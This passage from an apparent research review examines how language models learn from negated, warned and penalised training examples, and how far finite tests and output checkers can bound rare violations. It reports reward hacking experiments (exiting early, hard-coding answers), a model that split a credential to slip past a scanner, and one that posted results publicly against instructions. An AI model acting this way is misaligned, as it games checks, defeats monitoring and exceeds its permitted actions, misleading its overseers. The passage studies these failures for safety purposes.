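Ivanov also noted that the effect of repeated denials weakened with fewer training steps, and expects later experiments to find weaker effects than the first paper did. A forum user, gabeorosan, ran an informal follow-up in which a flat denial did little to reduce the model's belief in a story, while attributing the story to a fiction writer or having an expert reject it reduced belief considerably. When a reader asked whether the model had only learned to disbelieve that one fact, gabeorosan agreed that this and differences in phrasing explained most of the result.

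Retracted scientific papers may be a real-world example, since publishers often leave the text unchanged and add a notice at the top. In rough early tests, the researchers found models that repeated a retracted paper's conclusion when asked about its subject, but reported the retraction when asked about the paper itself. They did not treat this as firm evidence, because the models may also have trained on a copy from before the retraction.

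### Code marked "do not use"

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, had already found a similar effect in code. Enkhbayar fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on different mixtures of code and text. Some of the code contained security flaws and was either presented as correct or wrapped in warnings such as "DO NOT USE". Enkhbayar then asked the fine-tuned models for ordinary functions, such as database queries.

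| Extra training | Outputs with vulnerable code | Outputs with the training format, such as "DO NOT USE" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 0% |
| Vulnerable code presented as correct | 83.3% | 0% |
| Vulnerable code with warnings | 76.7% | 100% |
| Descriptions of the flaws, without code | 33.3% | 12% |
| Indirect mentions, as in fiction or news | 23.3% | 0% |
| Secure code only | 10.0% | 0% |

Enkhbayar doesn't state how many outputs these percentages are based on. All the rates of vulnerable code would fit 30 outputs per row, with 23 vulnerable ones after warned training and 25 after direct training. If so, the gap between warned training and no training is far too large to be chance. The gap between warned and direct training is uncertain, and the warnings could have reduced the true rate by 20 percentage points without the test detecting it. Enkhbayar's description of the two as "statistically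 indistinguishable" therefore doesn't mean they were equally harmful.

The last column suggests that the model learned to write a warning followed by flawed code. Every output after training on examples with warnings included the warning, so the model had not ignored the label. It imitated its training examples successfully, even though a user who asked for a working function would get one marked "do not use".

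Enkhbayar's explanation is that the network represents warning about a flaw and writing one in the same way. The evidence comes from a second model, Gemma-2-2B, in which a feature associated with code execution was about equally active for vulnerable code with and without warnings. But both kinds of text contain the same kind of code, so some overlap is expected, and the model could still represent the warning separately.

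The paper also reports that changing the system prompt failed to correct the behaviour, except when the prompt told the model that its training might be compromised. That change reduced the rate of vulnerable code to 0 per cent. Enkhbayar considers it impractical, because someone has to know about the problem first and the model may then refuse too many requests.

### Warnings about cheating on tests

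A later informal experiment, done in a couple of days, applied the method of Mayne and colleagues to reward hacking, which means gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task. Two copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B were trained on documents about ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending the program with a success code before the tests run. One copy's documents presented the tricks as facts, and the other's added warnings at the start and end. When asked about reward hacking afterwards, both copies mentioned the tricks much more often than the original model did.

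The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. Each version of the model had two training runs on 93 programming problems with faulty tests. The original model didn't learn to cheat in either run. Both versions trained on the documents did so more often, with large differences between runs. They mostly cheated by writing the expected answers into the program rather than using the tricks in the documents.

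The experiment also measured broader bad behaviour in the models before reinforcement learning. The original model scored 0.023. Two runs with the plain documents scored 0.062 and 0.142, and two with the warned documents scored 0.147 and 0.073. These scores can't establish whether the warnings helped or hurt. The clearest result is that documents with warnings taught the model what the tricks were, as expected, because a useful warning has to describe what it warns against.

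### Labels that work as switches

A label can work well if the developer uses it to confine a behaviour to certain contexts. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the training prompt explicitly requests the unwanted behaviour, for example by telling the model to "hard-code the solution to pass the tests". When later prompts omit that request, the model shows less of the behaviour than it would after ordinary training on the same examples.

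This seems to conflict with negation neglect, because here the added words do limit what the model learns. One proposed explanation is that the request mainly stops the behaviour from spreading to other kinds of misconduct, while negation neglect concerns the fact or behaviour in the training text itself. Also, neither effect is complete. In an experiment Ivanov cites, a prompt of this kind reduced reward hacking from 79 to 37 per cent, still far above the 0.2 per cent rate before reinforcement learning.

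*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a stricter version for dangerous biological knowledge. The model trains on each hazardous question twice, once followed by a refusal and once followed by a special marker and the hazardous answer. It never learns to write the marker, and nobody supplies it in normal use, so an ordinary request should receive the refusal. The refusals train the model on the right response when the label is absent, which the imitated warnings did not do. But the model has still learned to produce the forbidden content, and adding the marker to a request elicits it.

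In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), prompts that only resembled the training label raised the rate of misconduct. Prompts that negated the label often did too, although the strength of this effect varied widely between training runs. A model that behaves this way has learned to respond to certain words rather than to the meaning of the whole prompt. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) addresses this by including examples that contradict the rule "misbehave whenever those words appear". In about a quarter of its examples of good behavior, the prompt quotes the harmful instruction and tells the model not to obey it.

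### The 2023 benchmark on negated sentences

Examples can also fail when a simple wrong rule fits them all. García-Ferrero and colleagues' 2023 benchmark contains 381,300 sentences in eleven patterns, such as "Bills are commonly part of birds" and "Bills are never part of birds". Models had to judge whether each sentence was true. After fine-tuning on all the patterns, Vicuna-13B got 95.7 per cent of new sentences right, compared with about 90 per cent for two human testers on a sample. But training on a single pattern never generalized to all the others.

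The models sometimes reversed almost every answer on the type of sentence missing from their training. A model trained only on sentences without negation got 95.7 per cent of such sentences right but only about 6 per cent of the negated ones. A model trained only on negated sentences got about 96 per cent of those right but 4.5 per cent of the sentences without negation.

The training examples explain these results. A model that sees only negated sentences can label them all correctly by ignoring "never" and answering "false" whenever the two things belong together. The same rule gives the wrong answer to every sentence without negation. In the patterns about opposites, every negated sentence is true, as in "Expenditure and income are the same thing in no context", so a model can answer "true" whenever it finds a negation, without using the meanings of the other words. García-Ferrero and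 colleagues conclude that the models relied on superficial cues.

In another, more encouraging experiment, they trained Vicuna-13B on affirmative sentences and one type of negation, and how far the training carried over depended on the type. When they used words that only negate, such as "not" and "no", the model got more than 95 per cent right on all six overlapping types in the benchmark. When they used negations that apply to a whole clause, it got only 34.6 per cent right on negations attached to something other than the verb.

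Later researchers found that models could do better on negation without more examples of it. In *This is not a Disimprovement*, Barreto and Jana (2025) improved accuracy on one class of negated statements by up to 25 percentage points with prompts that gave the model a warning or a persona. *Represented but misread* (2026) examined OLMo 2 and Apertus before the training that turns such models into assistants. Simple probes of the models' internal states correctly classified every negated statement in the test as true or false, although both models almost always answered "False". Later training fixed this. Some earlier failures may therefore have come from how models turned information into answers rather than from a lack of information about "not".

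### What a penalty teaches

Penalties avoid the central problem of imitated labels because they make the forbidden output less likely. Penalties alone can be enough for some purposes. Cheng cites work by Yao and colleagues in which training a model only on what to avoid made it as safe as standard training on human feedback did, with 2 per cent of the computation.

But a penalty can also teach a model the forbidden content. *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text* (Roger, 2023) demonstrated this with Pythia-160M, a very small language model, and passwords of 16 symbols from a set of 26. Roger first trained the model to write random passwords after the word "regular". He then penalised 2,560 particular passwords in that context, 60 times each. Finally, he trained the model to write 95 per cent of the penalised passwords after the word "reverse", and checked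 whether it would also write the other 5 per cent, which had appeared in its training only as outputs to avoid.

It did so slightly more often than chance. The average probability of each correct symbol rose by 13 per cent, from about 3.8 to 4.3 per cent. This made a whole password about seven times as likely as chance, but the probability was still only about 1 in 6 × 10^21. Roger measured the effect at its strongest point during training. The effect required several special conditions, including a half-frozen network during the penalty stage and a different word before the passwords in the last stage.

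The experiment shows that a model can produce text that appeared only in penalised training examples. It doesn't show that penalties fail as bans, because the penalty made the passwords extremely unlikely after "regular". Roger also points out that someone with access to the model's probabilities could recover the penalised text by looking for suspiciously low values.

Roger applied the penalty through direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. Its loss for one pair is

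−log σ(β[Δ(preferred) − Δ(rejected)]),

where Δ is the change in an output's log-probability since the start of training, β is a positive constant and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Only the difference matters, so both outputs can become less likely. Suppose each starts at 40 per cent. If the preferred output falls to 20 per cent and the rejected one to 4 per cent, the loss improves, but the share of all other outputs rises from 20 to 76 per cent.

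*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred output's probability. This can be harmless if the outputs that become more likely are just as good. But when the preferred and rejected outputs are similar in meaning, the words that gain the most probability often have the opposite meaning. For example, a model trained to prefer "no" to "never" could become more likely to answer "yes".

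*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) identifies another problem with penalising outputs that are already rare. In the forest-floor example, suppose "mushroom" has a probability of 1 per cent, "fern" 80 per cent and "log" 19 per cent. The same penalty step reduces "mushroom" to 0.2 per cent, but it also raises "fern" to 88 per cent and cuts "log" to 11 per cent, so most of the change affects permitted words. The paper proposes weakening the penalty once the rejected output is very unlikely.

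It can also be unclear which part of an output deserves the penalty. *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation* (2019) penalised malicious sentences such as "i shall take my revenge". This worked, but it made almost every word in those sentences less likely, including the harmless opening. Similarly, penalising a picture of a forest with one mushroom doesn't show whether the problem is the mushroom, the moss or the light.

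Training a model to imitate wrong answers can still help if something outside the model reverses their effect. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) trained one version of a model on correct answers and another on incorrect ones, and used both to judge new answers. The second version gave plausible mistakes a higher probability and correct answers a lower one, although it had seen no correct answers during fine-tuning. It is therefore a good detector of mistakes if a high probability from it counts against an answer. The image service that discards pictures of mushrooms uses its recogniser in the same way.

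### Faults of presentation and limits of examples

If a model learns correctly from the same information in another form, the failure came from how the information was presented. Negation neglect is a failure of this kind. "Ed Sheeran did not win" gave the model no more information about the medal than the longer documents with their denials, but it prevented the false belief. The code marked with warnings is probably a similar case, because the model had to imitate the code it was supposed to avoid. But Enkhbayar did not test penalties on that code, so this is an inference.

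Rewording the sentences about opposites could not have excluded the rule "true if there is a negation" as long as every negated sentence in the set was true. A finite number of false negated sentences was enough to exclude it, so the benchmark failures show that these particular examples were inadequate, not that every finite set would be.

A developer can penalise only the outputs she has found, and better presentation can't remove this limit. If nobody tries a certain prompt during training, no penalty applies directly to the mushrooms the model would produce in response, and penalties on other mushrooms may or may not prevent them.

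## How much reliability finite training and testing can support

A developer can estimate how often an image generator draws a mushroom even if she can't find every prompt that leads it to draw one. Suppose she gives it the standing instruction "don't generate a mushroom", and none of its next 3,000 pictures shows one. This supports the conclusion that it rarely draws mushrooms, though not that it never does, and she can calculate an upper limit on how often it draws them.

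### What 3,000 clean pictures show

If each picture independently has a probability *p* of showing a mushroom, the probability that *n* pictures contain no mushrooms is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 3,000 pictures, this is 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.1 per cent. A generator with a higher rate would have failed the test more than 95 per cent of the time, so passing it gives an upper bound of about 0.1 per cent on the violation rate, with 95 per cent confidence. For other large tests with no violations, the bound is roughly 3/*n*.

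A rate of 0.1 per cent still allows about 1,000 mushrooms in a million pictures. A larger test can lower the bound, but no finite test can bring it to zero. A bound of one in a million requires about 3 million pictures without a mushroom, and a single mushroom among them would raise the bound to about 1.6 in a million.

After such a test, the probability of "never" depends on the starting weights given to the hypotheses, as it did for Carnap. Knowing how the program works can help to set those weights. For a language model, this knowledge usually makes "never" less probable, because a standard model gives every possible next word a probability above zero. It could therefore in principle write any forbidden sentence, unless its developers exclude improbable words.

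### Rare violations in heavy use

A program that breaks a ban once in a million requests will break it about once a day if it receives a million requests a day. Developers' tests are usually far too small to reveal such a rate. According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of requests, while deployed language models process billions every day.

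Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much a small test can miss. They put 313 harmful requests to five language models trained to refuse them. They first generated one answer to each request by always choosing the most probable next word, then sampled 10,000 answers to each.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 tries |
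|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another model judged the answers, and its mistakes could inflate the last column. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag about 63 per cent of requests even if every answer was harmless. But it flagged only 17.9 per cent of requests for Olmo-3-7B, so its false-alarm rate is probably below one in 10,000. All five models tested are fairly small.

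Angell and colleagues also found a way to estimate the rate of rare failures with fewer samples. They altered a model's internal states to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and corrected for the change. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a violation. With 500 samples, they could estimate rates of about one in 10,000, where plain sampling would usually find no violations. The method requires access to the model's internals, and it can underestimate the rate if the altered model seldom produces some kind of violation that the original does.

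### When use differs from the test

The bound of 3/*n* assumes that the tested pictures are independent draws and that later use resembles the test. The probably-approximately-correct guarantee for training also depends on these assumptions.

The pictures are not independent if the developer makes 100 from each of only 30 prompts. If the prompt alone determines whether a mushroom appears, her 3,000 pictures contain no more information than 30 would, and 30 pictures without a mushroom lower the upper bound on the violation rate only to 9.5 per cent.

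The second assumption fails under distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was trained or tested on and those that arise in use. Suppose the generator draws mushrooms in 5 per cent of forest pictures and in no others, and 1 per cent of the test pictures are of forests. Its average rate is then 0.05 per cent, and it has a 22 per cent chance of drawing no mushrooms in 3,000 tests. If forests make up 40 per cent of users' requests in autumn, the same generator's violation rate rises to 2 per cent, which is 20 times the bound.

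A change in the mix of inputs is called covariate shift. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) presents a way to estimate a model's performance under such a shift before deployment, and tests it on hospital records. In the mushroom case, a developer who expects more forests could give them more weight when she analyses her results. But her test included only about 30 forest pictures, so she would still know little about how the model performs on forests.

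Even rewording a request can have a large effect. Angell and colleagues had another language model paraphrase 309 of their harmful requests, 25 times each, without trying to trick the models. For one question about spreading xenophobia, they estimated that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer about once in a million tries, but 19 per cent of the time for the worst of the 25 paraphrases. They could still predict the worst risk among requests they had set aside, but they had divided the paraphrases at random, so those requests closely resembled the ones they had measured.

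Reliability can also fall when the requests stay the same but the program changes. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) examined a method that gives a set of possible answers, using labelled examples to make the set large enough to contain the right one at a chosen rate. On one group of questions, the set contained the right answer 90.2 per cent of the time when the models ran with the same settings as for the labelled examples. When the settings differed in numerical precision or randomness, this fell to 63.9 per cent on average and 50.8 per cent in the worst combinations. More cautious versions of the method nearly always restored the intended rate, but they allow for a known range of settings, which is easier than allowing for every prompt users might write.

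### Models that pass the same test and differ elsewhere

Two programs can have the same test results but behave differently in use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that ordinary training easily produces such pairs. They trained 50 copies of an image-recognition network on the same pictures, changing only the random seed, which sets chance details such as the network's starting numbers. On the standard test, the copies' accuracy averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test pictures, it averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's standard score did little to predict how well it handled altered pictures.

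D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on new cases from the training source. The copies of the network differed in how much worse they did on the pixelated pictures. If those pictures had only been harder, all the copies should have got worse by about the same amount. The training examples therefore underdetermined how a network would treat such pictures, and chance details of training decided which rule each copy followed.

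Researchers have since found similar variation in language models. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the same fine-tuning of a small Llama model could produce a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed, although some of that gap came from randomness in the model's answers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the predictions of models trained with different seeds agreed sooner and more reliably on frequent words and function words than on rare words and content words. This suggests that two such models are more likely to agree about "not" than about "morel", though they could agree on when a word appears without agreeing on what it means.

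The programs that language models write can vary in the same way. *ArrivalBench* (2026) tested generated programs that process data such as sales records. Some passed a one-time test but stored a sale twice if it arrived twice in one batch. Given the same prompt and tasks, one model included a check for such duplicates in only some of its programs. Programs with the check also crashed more often than those without it in 9 of 13 comparisons.

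Changing the training procedure doesn't always produce a better model with the same test results. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) studied models that behave badly in general after training on a narrow task. For one such task, the researchers varied the training schedule to look for models that fitted the task equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong examples, though other changes might have worked.

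The design of a network can matter far more than its random seed. *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* (2025) compared four designs that all scored above 99.7 per cent on familiar kinds of test pictures. On new combinations of familiar elements, two scored about 83 and 79 per cent, and the other two scored almost zero. A developer could not have used the familiar test to choose between the designs. She would have needed a test on which they gave different answers. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) defines the smallest test that can decide between two models of this kind, but such a test separates only the candidates the developer already has.

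### Checking every picture

An image service can check each picture before delivery instead of relying on the generator alone. It then has to judge whether each picture shows a mushroom, rather than establish that no picture ever will. If the generator draws a mushroom in 0.1 per cent of its pictures and the checker misses 1 per cent of those, about 10 of every million pictures generated will show a mushroom and reach users.

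A developer can also test a checker more easily than a generator, because mushroom pictures are easy to collect. If a checker catches all 3,000 mushrooms in a test, its miss rate is at most about 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. If the generator also produces 3,000 pictures without mushrooms, the two together would deliver at most about one mushroom per million pictures. Showing this would take 6,000 tests instead of 3 million. Both bounds hold together with at least 90 per cent confidence.

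These calculations assume that the two programs' errors are independent, so that the checker catches the generator's accidental mushrooms as reliably as it caught those in its own test. But the checker also learned from finite examples, perhaps from the same collection of pictures, so both programs may fail on the same cases, such as a small brown mushroom half hidden by leaves. If the checker misses 30 per cent of the generator's accidental mushrooms, the rate is 300 per million instead of 10, and if it misses all of them, the rate stays at 1,000 per million, the same as without a checker.

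There is good evidence that language models share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, whereas random choices would match a third of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

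Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, used GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two answers was better. The judges were right in 91 to 93 per cent of cases, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. Such correlated errors would make a second checker much less useful. One checker that misses 1 per cent of mushrooms would let through 10 of the 1,000 mushrooms per million pictures. Adding a second checker with the same miss rate would reduce that to 0.1 if their misses were independent, but only to about 5.6 if the correlation between their misses were 0.56. These judges compared texts, so the correlation for mushroom recognisers could be higher or lower.

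Using more judges has limited benefits for the same reason. Hossain and colleagues estimate the number of independent judges that *n* judges are worth as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten smaller judges with a correlation of 0.21 were worth only about 3.5 independent ones. Mixing strong and weak judges made the errors less alike, but a majority vote of the three leading models was still slightly more accurate on the main dataset than a vote of the mixed group.

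A checker helps most if it is clearly more capable than the program it checks. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro chose between answers revised with and without a user's feedback. It correctly preferred the version with feedback 80.8 per cent of the time when the much weaker Qwen3-8B had written both, but only 54.6 per cent when Gemini 3 Flash had. The problems that Flash failed to fix were also hard for Gemini 3.1 Pro to notice.

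Building the checker in a different way may not make its errors independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised judge models and found that both were often wrong in the same places. The vendor of one specialised judge warns that it may read negation literally. Any checker that has to interpret "no mushrooms unless they are poisonous" faces this risk, but a mushroom recogniser avoids it because it never processes the ban.

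Checking outputs one at a time can also miss a violation spread across several. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that split a password-like credential into two pieces so that a scanner would never find it whole. OpenAI responded by monitoring whole sequences of actions as well as single ones.

### Approved lists and proofs

A service can promise never to deliver a banned picture if it gives up making new pictures. Suppose it delivers only pictures from a library of 5,000, and people have inspected every one. The ban then has to hold for only those 5,000 pictures, and no prompt, however unusual, can produce a picture outside the library. The promise still depends on careful inspection and on software that delivers only approved pictures. The drawback is that a user who asks for a badger on a bicycle will get one only if the library already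 has it.

Formal proof allows more variety because it can cover infinitely many pictures without testing any of them. For example, a drawing program might start with a blank page and be able to add only trees, rocks, ferns and logs from a fixed set of shapes. The blank page contains no mushroom shape and no permitted step adds one, so no picture the program makes will ever contain a mushroom shape, however many steps it takes.

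But the proof covers only shapes in the program, and a flat rock on top of an upright log may look very much like a mushroom. To exclude such pictures, the developer would need a formal definition of "depicts a mushroom", and nobody has one that covers every photograph and drawing. Similarly, a developer can easily make software unable to output the word "mushroom", but it may still write "toadstool".

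A proof can also cover the software around a neural network. A developer could prove that the service never delivers a picture that its recogniser has rejected. That guarantee would hold without exception, but the service could still deliver a picture containing mushrooms if the recogniser missed them.

### Near misses and typical cases

Well-chosen examples can teach a learner more about a ban than many typical ones. The learner in the earlier example considers only the 16 bans that list features such as caps and stems. If the teacher labels a mushroom with all four features as forbidden and all four pictures with neither a cap nor a stem as permitted, 12 of the 16 bans still fit, even though these are clear, typical cases. The three pictures that identified the ban earlier were near misses, which lie just inside or just outside the ban's boundary.

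Near misses also help when the boundary is gradual. Suppose 1,000 pictures slowly turn a lamp into a mushroom, and the right label changes from permitted to forbidden once along the way. If the learner knows there is only one change, labels for the two pictures on either side of it settle all 1,000. A learner without a teacher who knows where the change is can still find it with about ten labels, by repeatedly asking about the middle of the remaining range. Labels for ten randomly chosen pictures would leave the change somewhere in a stretch of about 170 pictures on average.

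These savings depend on knowing which boundary to explore. The lamp series gives no information about truffles, so a teacher needs several kinds of near miss as well as varied typical cases. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) describes a result by Kawata and colleagues in which varied training data led a network to a method that also worked on unfamiliar cases, while uniform data led it to a shortcut based on position. How the near misses are presented also matters, because negation neglect suggests that a network trained to imitate forbidden ones may learn to produce them.

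For testing, D'Amour and colleagues recommend a similar approach, which they call contrastive evaluation. A tester changes one detail of an example and checks whether the model's response changes as it should. For a mushroom recogniser, she could use two copies of a forest photograph that differ only in whether a mushroom is present. But a test of such pairs can't provide the 3/*n* bound, because it isn't a random sample of what users request. She needs the pairs to find out which rule the model follows, and a random sample of requests to estimate how often it will fail.

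Better examples may not help if a model breaks a ban for another reason. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that a model it had told to post results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, followed a benchmark's conflicting instructions and posted the results publicly on GitHub. The report does not show that a shortage of examples was the cause.
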